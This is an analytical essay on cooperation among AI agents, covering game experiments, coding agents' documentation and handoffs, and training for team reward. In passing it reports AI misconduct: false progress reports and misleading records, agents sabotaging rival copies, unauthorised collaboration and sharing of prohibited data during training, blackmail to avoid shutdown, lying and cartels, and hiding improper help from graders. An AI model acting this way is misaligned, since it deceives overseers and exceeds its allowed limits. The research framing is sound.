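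Some recent models appear to value other agents' gains for their own sake. In one condition of an October experiment, *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose roughly as if the other agent's credits counted as much as its own. But it would let the other agent be discontinued for a modest payment only if the two were similar enough, for instance in their goals. The paper concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol cooperates partly out of regard for others and partly out of calculation.

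Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) that recent models also often help a peer without any shared reward, even when helping bypasses an intended review. However, GPT-6 Luna stopped helping when it had very few turns for its own task.

### Different products and different prompts

Like o3 and o3-mini, all these models are separate products, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reward training. Companies choose different training texts, example answers and model sizes, and they rarely publish the rewards they use. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that recent models without reasoning may defect because developers now train nearly all models on text that earlier reasoning models produced. If so, a conventional model could defect because of another model's reward training, which blurs the contrast between reasoning and conventional models. Switching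 reasoning on or off in a single model doesn't isolate the effect of reward training either, because the weights stay the same.

The tests also gave models different instructions. Yadav and colleagues asked them to maximise group revenue, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, and Tewolde and colleagues asked each model to maximise its own points. A model could look generous in the first test and ruthless in the last without any change in its weights, because the payoffs in all three exist only as text in the prompt.

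Models differ in how strongly they respond to instructions to serve the group or the individual player. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to write both kinds of strategy for social dilemmas. It then compared how the strategies behaved against every possible sequence of opponents' moves. In all three games, the two kinds differed least for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Two models could therefore differ in a cooperation test because one responds more strongly to its instructions, even if they behave alike without any.

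*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) is the best attempt to compare otherwise similar models. The researchers tested 41 open models in six economic games, including models from several families that have both an ordinary and a "thinking" version. They scored each model's behaviour from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome when everyone plays selfishly. Their analysis controlled for model family, size and mathematical ability.

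Thinking versions were 0.02 closer to the selfish end, with a 95% interval from 0.07 in the cooperative direction to 0.11 in the selfish direction. A model ten times larger was 0.05 to 0.06 closer to the best outcome for the group. So there is no sign of a large general loss of cooperation in thinking models, but the interval includes a loss about twice as big as the gain from a tenfold increase in size.

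The games seem to measure something relevant to real work. When the same models worked in teams to analyse data under a shared budget, those that had cooperated better in certain games wrote better reports, even after Kumar and colleagues controlled for general ability. But even a clear difference between a model's thinking and ordinary versions would not show which stage of training caused it, because the thinking version usually gets extra training on example answers as well as on rewards, and the ordinary version may have had reward training too.

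## Records of documentation, handoffs and shared code in agents' work

Coding agents often leave work that runs but is hard for other people or agents to build on. Records of their work show this for documentation, half-finished tasks and code that several agents edit at once. The records rarely show why, because nearly all of them cover models only after training had ended. An agent may leave no note because training removed the habit, because nobody asked for one, or because it ran out of room to write.

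### Changes that pass the tests but aren't ready to merge

A pull request is a proposed change to a shared codebase, which other developers review before they merge it into the main version. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared such reviews with automatic tests. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task had taken the projects' human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours.

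The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could merge without changes.

| Fault | Four attempts that passed the tests | Eleven that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests written for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 75% | 89% |
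| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Three of the four passing attempts had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt ready to merge, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on a whole task.

The agent was instructed to implement the requested change fully. METR spent most of its effort on the instructions about testing and version control, yet all four passing attempts lacked adequate tests. Those instructions may have been more about checking the code than about writing permanent tests, but it is still hard to blame the inadequate tests on a lack of guidance. Failing attempts had inadequate documentation only slightly more often than passing ones, so difficulty with the main problem doesn't seem to explain the poor documentation, although the comparison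 includes only four passing attempts.

In its first study, METR did not review human work in the same way, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR added a human baseline in a second study, from March 2026. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, of which 265 had passed the automatic tests. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and they did not know who had written which changes. They accepted 68% of the human changes, so METR treated this as the highest rate that any model could be expected to reach. Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' test-passing changes would not have been merged.

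The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes: the change did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality, for instance because it ignored the project's standards. Only poor quality is similar to leaving out a note, since the other two are mistakes that the tests failed to catch. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, removed leftover debugging files itself and did not count documentation as a separate reason. The study is therefore better evidence about code quality in general than about whether agents document their work.

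People did better, but the comparison favours them. Each agent had one attempt, while human authors usually revise their changes after review. A maintainer may also have recognised a change that the project had already accepted.

### Documentation in real pull requests

Agents in ordinary use write documentation. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 33,097 pull requests by coding agents in public projects and found that 41.5% changed some documentation. One project supplied 8,911 of these pull requests, so it could strongly affect that percentage.

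They also studied 557 recorded coding sessions. Agents read or wrote documentation in about 57% of the sessions, consulting it 1,615 times and writing it 1,401 times. A quarter of these interactions involved agents' own working notes, such as plans and logs, and another 35% involved instruction files that projects keep for agents.

Gao and Chen point out that no benchmark rewards documentation work, which means that much of the documentation agents write may be unrewarded cooperation. But developers can train agents on rewards that no public benchmark uses, and an agent may have been following an instruction file or a user's request. The study did not try to determine why an agent wrote something, because no one can tell that from a log of its actions.

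In pull requests with several commits (saved steps) that changed both code and documentation, agents changed the code first 4.7 times as often as they changed the documentation first. Documentation therefore tends to come late, when a length penalty or token limit is most likely to cut it off.

It is harder to say whether people document more than agents do. Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026), in *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, counted 1,478 documentation-related pull requests by agents and 519 by people. Their source held about 33,600 pull requests by agents and 6,600 by people, which puts the documentation share at about 4% for agents and 8% for people. But the agent count covers only the more popular projects, so agents' true rate is higher than 4% by an unknown amount.

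Many of these pull requests also had documentation as their main purpose. Writing documentation as the task itself is different from adding a note to a bug fix, as agent A does.

Agents' descriptions of their own changes are about as accurate as people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) scored descriptions by how similar in meaning they were to the changes. Agents' messages for single commits scored slightly higher than people's (0.72 against 0.68), while their summaries of whole pull requests scored slightly lower (0.86 against 0.88). A description that restates the change scores well on such a measure. Warning B about the second function would add little to A's score, because A's fix did not touch that function.

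Human developers also leave some pull requests without descriptions. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, found that developers write descriptions more often for complex changes and in mature projects, which suggests that they write them where they are most useful. An agent that leaves a trivial fix undescribed may be doing what a sensible colleague would do. A fair comparison must match agents' tasks with human tasks of similar difficulty.

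### Half-finished work and the next session

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. An agent therefore often works on a long project in separate sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes what happened when the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model had only a brief request to work from, such as to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website.

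The agent tended to attempt the whole website at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, the agent found the feature half-built and undocumented, had to guess what had happened, and spent a lot of time getting the basic website to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session sometimes saw that much was already working and declared the job finished.

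Nobody had told the agent to prepare a handoff, and an agent can't write a final note once its session has run out of context. It could have kept notes as it worked, as a careful engineer might, but not doing so doesn't show that it was unwilling to help.

To address these problems, Anthropic asked the agent for the missing records. In the first session, the agent wrote a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and started a progress file. In each later session, it had to work in small steps and leave an update for the next session. Anthropic reports that this solved the problems, but the company changed several things at once, so the benefit of the notes alone is unclear.

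KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured that benefit directly. They interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points as it worked on 75 real software problems. A second agent then took over the same files with either no record of the earlier work, a full log, a free-form summary or a structured note. The table compares successors that had only the files with those that also had a summary. A step is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

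| Successor model | Median steps: files only | Median steps: with summary | Solved: files only | Solved: with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 | 53 | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemma | 49 | 33 | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| Devstral | 175 | 123 | 34.3% | 43.6% |

Successors without a record clearly did worse, mainly because they repeated work. Those given the summary took 30% to 46% fewer steps, but the increase in solved problems was statistically clear only for Devstral. Structured notes gave similar results. For Gemma, notes slightly lowered the success rate on unfinished work, which can happen when a note omits something crucial or the successor relies on it too heavily.

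The experimenters asked the Qwen model for its notes, so the experiment shows that a model can write useful notes but not that it would write them without being asked. It also shows that a developer who scores B only on its tests would miss most of a note's value. In the earlier worked example, A's note raised B's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. If the true benefit is 5 points, near the middle of the range in the table, training needs sixteen times as many attempts to detect it, or about 5,000 instead of 310 for a team of two.

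Some agents volunteer many notes that are of little use. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which 27 agents from several companies work together on goals such as raising money for charity. The agents write onboarding guides, handoff notes and lists of lessons learned. But they don't direct new agents to the guides, and later agents rarely consult the lists, so they relearn the same lessons.

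Records in the Village can also be misleading. After a charity politely turned down a tool the agents had built, the agents recorded its reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that the charity's teams were using it.

The Village is an uncontrolled experiment, but it gives reason not to measure cooperation by the number of notes, since a false note may be worse than none. Developers also can't rely on agents to judge their own handoffs. In a follow-up from March 2026, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person can see that it is mediocre.

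### Many agents in one codebase

For its August 2026 study of multi-agent systems, Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own computer, and all of them shared a forum and a codebase. Some teams were told simply to form groups and work together, others had set roles, and others had one agent acting as chief executive.

Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests that the team had merged by the end, and how much code the agents shared. To measure sharing, it takes the proportion of each file that other agents wrote and averages this over an agent's files, giving more weight to the files that the agent mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores

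$$\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}{0.9+0.1}=0.18.$$

An agent that shares no files scores 0, and one that mostly makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each team.

The two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the same files as their teammates but merged few of the changes. In teams of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unresolved. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. In one early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name, so some of the conflict may come from copies of the same model making the same choices at the same time.

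Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its changes while working on shared files, although code sharing was fairly low for every model.

Agents that keep to separate files may still be cooperating. Human teams also divide up a codebase, which prevents conflicts, but this becomes a problem when one part depends on another. All the games were poor, so we can't tell from them which way of working was better. Anthropic had no human teams for comparison, and neither measure records whether the agents explained their code to one another.

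Another of Anthropic's experiments put agents in direct conflict over shared code. Each of three copies of a model had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to shut down one another's programs and lock one another out. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or not at all, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Many truces began when an agent left a message or file that explained the conflict, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

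Those messages are a good example of helpful notes that agents write unprompted. Unlike A, though, these agents gave up part of their assignment to make peace.

### Broken promises and missing parts

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller teams, in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. They work on separate copies, so they can't see each other's code, but they can exchange messages at any time. The pair succeeds only if the combined program passes the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

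The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to message each other. This led to fewer conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. Agents agreed on who would edit which lines, for example, but not on what values the code should use.

The researchers read 50 failed attempts to find the causes:

- In 42%, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it had not.
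- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the combined program.
- In 26%, the agents failed to communicate properly, for instance because one left a direct question unanswered.

Unanswered questions and broken promises come closest to a failure to help, but the partner's success here also counts towards the agent's own result, so an agent gains nothing by letting its partner down. Carelessness or poor understanding seems a likelier cause than selfishness. Khatua and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that developers train models to distrust claims they cannot check. This is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a colleague whose code the agent cannot see. They also say that human teams, unlike these agents, usually benefit from extra members,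 but they did not test any people.

*MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one single-agent system and four multi-agent systems, each with two models, on 48 larger business and software tasks whose parts depend on one another. No system fully completed more than three tasks (6.25%) with either model. The single-agent system also completed three with one of the models, so the low scores mostly reflect how hard the tasks are.

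In nine of the business tasks, the researchers checked points where one part of a task needed the result of another. In the best-performing team, the two parts fitted together 36% of the time, contradicted each other 9% of the time, and had at least one result missing 56% of the time. In a software task, one agent wrote a command that could not work because it relied on a component its teammate never built.

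These agents were working on shared tasks, and the missing parts were assigned work, so failing to deliver them does not count as withholding unrewarded help.

### What a label for withheld information can show

Cemri and colleagues (2025) drew up the most widely used classification of such failures. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it has 14 types and comes with more than 1,600 annotated records from seven frameworks for building agent teams. One type is information withholding, in which an agent fails to share something relevant.

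Papers that use this label report very different rates of withholding. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports 0.8%, far below its 15.7% for needlessly repeating a step. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) reports over 18%. The lower withholding rate appears to be a share of all failures, while the higher one is a share of conversations. The higher rate also comes from small models, and some of the tasks gave agents private facts to share, so they had more to withhold.

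The original records may also understate the problem for agents like A and B. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the records came from systems in which agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. Agents that work in separate sessions have more chances to leave each other uninformed.

An agent recorded as "withholding" a fact may have refused to share it, forgotten to, or not realised that it mattered. Even an accurate rate of withholding would therefore be weak evidence of motive, although the word suggests a decision.

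### What newer models' gains suggest about the causes

There are at least four possible explanations for poor documentation and handoffs: training on automatic tests, too little context, missing instructions and weak ability.

METR suggests the first. Models trained on rewards that software can compute should improve most at whatever the software can check. In METR's second study, test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance. But the difference was only weakly significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a large margin of error, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

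Maintainers' acceptance of the models' code rose more slowly than test scores, but both rose over time, and the step from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. If training on tests steadily caused models to lose good habits, newer models should write code that maintainers judge worse, assuming that they had more of this training. The results are therefore evidence against steady loss as the main effect. They do not show that training on tests alone is harmless, because developers may have begun to reward code quality as well.

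Limited context clearly explains some of the bad handoffs. According to Anthropic's follow-up, Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, so Anthropic regularly restarted it with a structured handoff. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked this tendency, so Anthropic dropped the restarts and ran it in one continuous session. The newer model did better because it needed fewer handoffs, not necessarily because it wrote better ones. An agent that takes over work from a separate agent still needs that agent's notes.

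Missing instructions are the easiest cause to fix. The Qwen model wrote useful notes on request, and asking for a progress file helped Anthropic's agents. But instructions seem to help less with coordination, such as getting many agents to combine their edits. In the game-building teams, the three sets of instructions made little difference, while newer models did much better than older ones given the same instructions. Khatua and colleagues also found that improving the prompt helped only slightly.

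Greater ability is the simplest explanation for the newer models' gains in merging code, since an agent has to anticipate what others will change, but it doesn't explain everything. In a separate security test by Anthropic, teams running Mythos Preview found 266 software vulnerabilities and teams running Opus 4.8 found 41. Despite that difference, both models mostly kept to their own files in the game-building experiment, while Sonnet 5 shared more code. The experiment did not examine how Sonnet 5's training differed, so its better teamwork could come from a better understanding of other agents' work or from training that rewarded teamwork directly.

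## Experiments that reward the team or train cooperation directly

A developer whose agents don't leave notes can change the training to reward helping. Several experiments have made language models more cooperative this way. This help is rewarded, but it raises the related question of whether cooperation learned in training continues where it isn't rewarded.

### Cooperators that greedy partners exploit

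Piche and colleagues rewarded players in the coin game with the sum of both players' results. These players learned to cooperate fully, giving all the coins to whoever valued them more. When the researchers then matched them with players trained on individual reward, those players exploited them.

We can calculate how much a cooperator loses from the rules of the game. There are ten coins, worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other, and each player holds the winning hand half the time. Suppose a cooperator asks for every coin when it has the winning hand and none otherwise, while a greedy player always asks for every coin. The average results per round are then as follows.

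| Pairing | First player | Second player | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A cooperator and a greedy player | 25 | 52.5 | 77.5 |
| Two greedy players | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55 |

The greedy player gains only 2.5 by exploiting a cooperator, but the cooperator loses half its payoff.

Training against greedy partners would not necessarily solve this. If a cooperator facing a consistently greedy partner became greedy too, its own result would rise from 25 to 27.5, but the two players' combined result would fall from 77.5 to 55. A player rewarded for the combined result would therefore do better to let the greedy partner take the coins.

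There is little risk of other agents exploiting agent A for notes that take it almost no effort to write. The risk is greater when helping uses up A's limited tokens. If A's reward counted agent B's results as much as its own, B could keep asking A questions and never answer any, and A would have no reason to stop replying as long as B gained more than A lost.

### Cooperation that depends on the partner

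Piche and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment, an existing algorithm that they adapted for language models. Each player keeps its individual reward, but the update also takes into account how the player's actions affect its partner. For player 1, training moves the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(A_t^1+\beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^1\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi^1(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

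Here $A_t^1$ and $A_t^2$ are the two players' advantages in round $t$, and $\gamma$ makes distant rounds count less. $\beta$ sets how much the partner's advantage matters and is unrelated to the penalty for drift. With $\beta=0$, this is the ordinary update for individual reward.

The extra term multiplies the partner's advantage in the current round by the sum of player 1's own advantages in earlier rounds. Training therefore strengthens actions that benefit the partner if the game has gone well for player 1 so far (a positive sum), and actions that harm the partner if it has gone badly (a negative sum).

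Suppose $\beta=1$, later rounds count fully, and leaving the coins to the partner has an advantage of −0.5 for player 1 and +1 for the partner. If player 1's earlier advantages add up to 2, the weight on this action is −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5, so player 1 becomes more likely to leave the coins. If they add up to −2, the weight is −0.5 − 2 × 1 = −2.5, and player 1 becomes less likely to do so. Under individual reward, the weight would be −0.5 in both cases. A partner that is also learning then finds that it earns more by treating player 1 well.

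The researchers ran the training eight times for each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move. Against a player that always defects, they lost out only in the first round. In the game with hats, books and balls, pairs of trained players earned about 86% of what full cooperation would bring and lost little to greedy partners. In the coin game, trained players cooperated with cooperative partners and almost always demanded all the coins from greedy ones.

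In six of the eight runs, players learned to maximise the players' average reward. The researchers then used the six successful players from the coin game as fixed opponents for new players that trained on individual reward. The new players learned to cooperate because they could not earn more by exploiting these opponents. In the same game, a player trained the same way against GPT-5 nano had learned to exploit it. This is good evidence that the successful players resist exploitation, but a developer would still have to identify and discard the failed runs.

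Advantage Alignment uses the partner's results in training, so training takes into account the help it produces. It also depends on agents having earlier rounds together on which to base their behaviour. Agents often lack this history, for example when they work together only once.

Reciprocity can break down by accident even when agents have a history. In the game with hats, books and balls, one greedy request could make a trained player greedy for the rest of the game. Agents in real teams sometimes overlook messages, and a partner trained this way might treat an unanswered question as a refusal and stop helping.

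### Team reward for writers and programmers

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of small models on a shared reward. For the coding tasks, one model wrote a helper function while the other wrote the main function, and neither could see the other's work as it wrote. Software then combined the two functions and scored the program in stages:

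1. It checked that both functions were present and correctly defined.
2. It checked that the code followed the rules of the Python language.
3. It measured the share of tests that the program passed.
4. It added a bonus if the main function called the helper function and made use of it.

A program had to meet the requirements of each stage before it could earn anything for the next. Both models received the same total.

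The researchers used HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, and a second set they chose because its problems can sensibly be divided between two functions. One trained version also got a second attempt after software reported the errors in its first. Scores in the table are out of 100, and "cooperation" is the score for using the helper function.

| | HumanEval: tests | HumanEval: cooperation | Divisible problems: tests | Divisible problems: cooperation |
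|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 42.5 | 22.7 | 40.1 | 24.0 |
| Trained pair | 61.6 | 83.4 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| Trained pair with error reports | 68.4 | 84.9 | 75.0 | 86.3 |
| One larger untrained model | 64.8 | – | 63.4 | – |

The models learned to use each other's code, but the benefit depended on the problem. On the divisible problems, the trained pair passed more tests than a single model about as large as the two combined. On HumanEval, it passed slightly fewer unless it also received error reports, even though its cooperation score had almost quadrupled.

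In some programs, the main function included a backup in case the helper function failed. The tests reward this, and it is sensible when a programmer can't see a colleague's code.

Other pairs learned to write two summaries of the same text, one short and one detailed. The reward measured the summaries' lengths, the overlap in their vocabulary and their use of linking words such as "however". The trained pair's total score was 94.5 out of 100, compared with 23.2 for an untrained pair that also worked in parallel. Much of the gain came from getting the lengths right, and neither length nor linking words show that a summary is accurate.

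Every measure of cooperation in these experiments was part of the reward. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the trained programming agents explained their functions more clearly or helped a partner with a different kind of task. They also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, to encourage larger changes. Other helpful habits could therefore have improved or disappeared without being measured.

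Piche and colleagues describe earlier work by Park and others in 2025 that also used shared rewards to improve reasoning in groups of language models. As in the coding experiment, no model could gain by exploiting another, so success in such tasks is weak evidence about how the models would treat a partner whose interests conflict with their own.

### Cooperation where it earns nothing

The most striking evidence that trained cooperation can spread comes from large OpenAI models. OpenAI trains them to start subagents for parts of a task and to exchange information through an official collaboration tool. In most other training and testing, the models are supposed to work alone.

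Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) summarises reports that some agents in a 2026 test gave up their own scores to help others.

OpenAI's investigators found rare cases in which agents had collaborated during training even though the official tool was switched off. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes this to carry-over from multi-agent training, where collaborating is useful. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that training then reinforced the unauthorised collaboration. Over one training run, unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but more serious forms, such as sharing prohibited data, increased sharply.

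The cooperation could have been unrewarded only at the start of this process. Once sharing information helped agents score higher, training strengthened it like any other successful behaviour. To confirm that the habit began as carry-over, OpenAI would have to compare the model with a copy that never trained with the collaboration tool.

Carry-over may explain why agents looked for one another, but it doesn't explain why some gave up their own scores. Commentators have proposed that OpenAI trained groups of agents on the sum of their scores. Suppose five agents each earn 1 point for solving a task, and every agent's reward is the group's total. If one agent abandons its task to help two others solve tasks they would otherwise have failed, the total rises by 1, and training reinforces the sacrifice. The agent might then keep making such sacrifices in a test that scores each agent separately,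 much as the cooperators in the coin game kept giving coins to partners that exploited them.

This hypothesis is speculative. OpenAI confirms that it trains agents to work together, and it used team reward for its Dota 2 agents, but the commentators had to guess how it rewarded these models.

Alternatively, the agents may have been following instructions they found in their surroundings. A subagent normally does what the agent in charge tells it. If its training reward depends on the result of the agent in charge, it is rewarded for following instructions even when it doesn't know how its work will be used. It may then follow another agent's message in a test, even if this lowers its own score, without any training on summed scores.

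OpenAI found that agents adopted goals from one another and did not consistently distrust them, which supports part of this account. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the company considers subagent training an important reason agents deferred to others.

Agents that learned from group reward should make sacrifices when they expect the group to benefit, even if nobody asks, whereas agents that follow instructions should make them when asked, even if the group gains nothing. Both causes may have contributed, because accounts of the incident describe some agents that acted on assignments from others and some that volunteered after weighing the benefit to the group against the risk to themselves. OpenAI also quotes the reasoning of an agent that considered helping a peer even though its own task would not benefit.

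If agent A has learned from group reward, it might warn B about the second function without being asked. If it has only learned to follow instructions, it will probably write the note only when the developer asks for it, since B doesn't know to ask.

Under both explanations, the unrewarded help developed from something that earlier training had rewarded. The incident is therefore evidence that cooperation can outlast the reward that produced it, at least for a while. But the agents lost points in a test that did not update their weights, so we can't tell whether they would have kept making sacrifices if training had repeatedly penalised them for it.

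### Lessons that spread too far or not at all

Uncooperative lessons can also carry over to later games. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), groups of four language models played a series of social dilemmas, starting with very short games in which defecting is the rational choice. After each game, another model wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the players' prompts. In the final game, which was longer and allowed players to punish one another, these groups earned 27.4% less than groups that had played no earlier games.

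The lessons seem to have caused this, not the games themselves. When the researchers kept the games but replaced the strategic lessons with neutral advice, the average payoff rose from 153.6 to 251.1 tokens. With no earlier games, it was 211.7. Some players wrote that earlier games had shown defection to be inevitable, even though the final game gave them more reason to cooperate. The lessons were only text in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that reward training would have the same effect.

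Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, offer an economic theory of when training in some situations affects behaviour in others. In their model, an employer or developer can train an agent in only some situations, and in those the agent does what it learned. Training also changes the agent's bias, meaning the way its preferences differ from the developer's, and the new bias determines what it does in untrained situations.

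The new bias still partly reflects the old one, so the developer should generally overcorrect. For example, to get adequate notes on unfamiliar tasks, a developer might have to train agent A to write longer notes than it needs on familiar ones. If training can include only a small share of situations, the developer should still overcorrect, but can choose those situations almost as if training on them did not affect behaviour in others.

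The advantage of choosing training situations for their wider effects disappears if the bias can take any form, because A could then learn to leave notes for one kind of task without changing its behaviour elsewhere. We can't tell from the theory which case applies to language models. A few well-chosen training tasks may be enough if A has something like a general tendency to help, but if it has a separate habit for each kind of task, the developer has to train each one.

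### Training on reasons and character

A developer can try to teach a model the reasons for helpful acts instead of rewarding particular ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this approach on harmful behaviour. They put models into fictional dilemmas where an agent could reach its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

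Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

In another set of examples, a user faced a difficult ethical choice and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these examples achieved the same result as about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the answers was crucial. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

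Other models learned from documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

The gains from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training used tasks designed to teach harmless behaviour. This result is therefore weak evidence that good conduct would survive long training on automatic tests that ignore it. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods do not replace well-designed rewards, and that they would not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that encourage cheating.

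OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Documents about bad behaviour made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference which kind of document was used.

The companies used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain why the results differ. If later training in reasoning can remove what a model learned from documents, a document about considerate handoffs might have little effect on agent A by the end of its training.

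Anthropic has also had mixed results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, because they chose to report methods that had transferred unusually well.

None of these experiments tested whether agents help one another. A comparable experiment could first teach agent A why the next programmer needs to know about hidden dependencies, perhaps by having it advise users who are handing over their own work. Researchers could then reward A only for passing automated tests and check whether it leaves usable notes in unfamiliar projects.

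### What else the reward encourages

A bonus for cooperation can encourage acts that earn the bonus without helping. Some HumanEval problems, such as finding the length of a piece of text, are too simple to divide between two programmers. Liu and colleagues found that on these problems, the program could earn the bonus with a main function that only called the helper function and returned its answer. This also made training unstable, which is partly why the researchers created their set of divisible problems.

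A bonus for every note would have the same problem, because A would earn it even for notes that B doesn't need. Rewarding A for B's success instead would give A less reason to write empty notes, but it would bring back the credit assignment and lazy agent problems. The sharing bonus in the ten-agent game avoided some of these problems because software could check that each piece of information was genuine, but it is harder to check that a warning about code is useful.

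To discourage free-riding, a developer might give larger rewards to agents that appear to contribute more. Anderson expects this to encourage agents to exaggerate their contributions, or to hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. These are predictions rather than experimental findings, but they show how such rewards could conflict with good handoffs. Agent A could get a larger reward for emphasising what it achieved in a handoff note than for admitting what it left unfinished.

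Training agents to resist exploitation may also make them treat others badly. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left out both for Opus 4.8, but that doesn't show how much each contributed. The result still suggests that developers who try to protect an agent from greedy partners should check how it treats honest ones.

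A group can end up worse off even when its agents cooperate more. When Madmoun and Lahlou let players exchange short messages in the game with punishment, contributions to the common pool rose from 48% to 71%, but the average payoff fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They say that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Exploitation only moves tokens between players, and larger contributions increase the total, so the fall must have come from tokens lost through punishment. When they raised the multiplier on contributions from 1.6 to 4, messages led every player to contribute fully and raised the average payoff from 457.9 to 480 tokens.

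Agents can also help each other do things they shouldn't. If A's reward includes B's test results, training will make A more likely to send any message that helps B pass, whether it contains a useful warning or a stolen answer. OpenAI's agents cooperated in this sense when they shared information in tasks they were supposed to do alone.

A developer could have another model read the agents' messages and penalise improper help. Anderson warns that if improper help still leads to high rewards, agents may learn to hide it from the grader. The developer would also need to stop such help from raising the score, for instance by giving A and B different tests so that a copied answer is useless. A's warning about the second function would still help B just as much.
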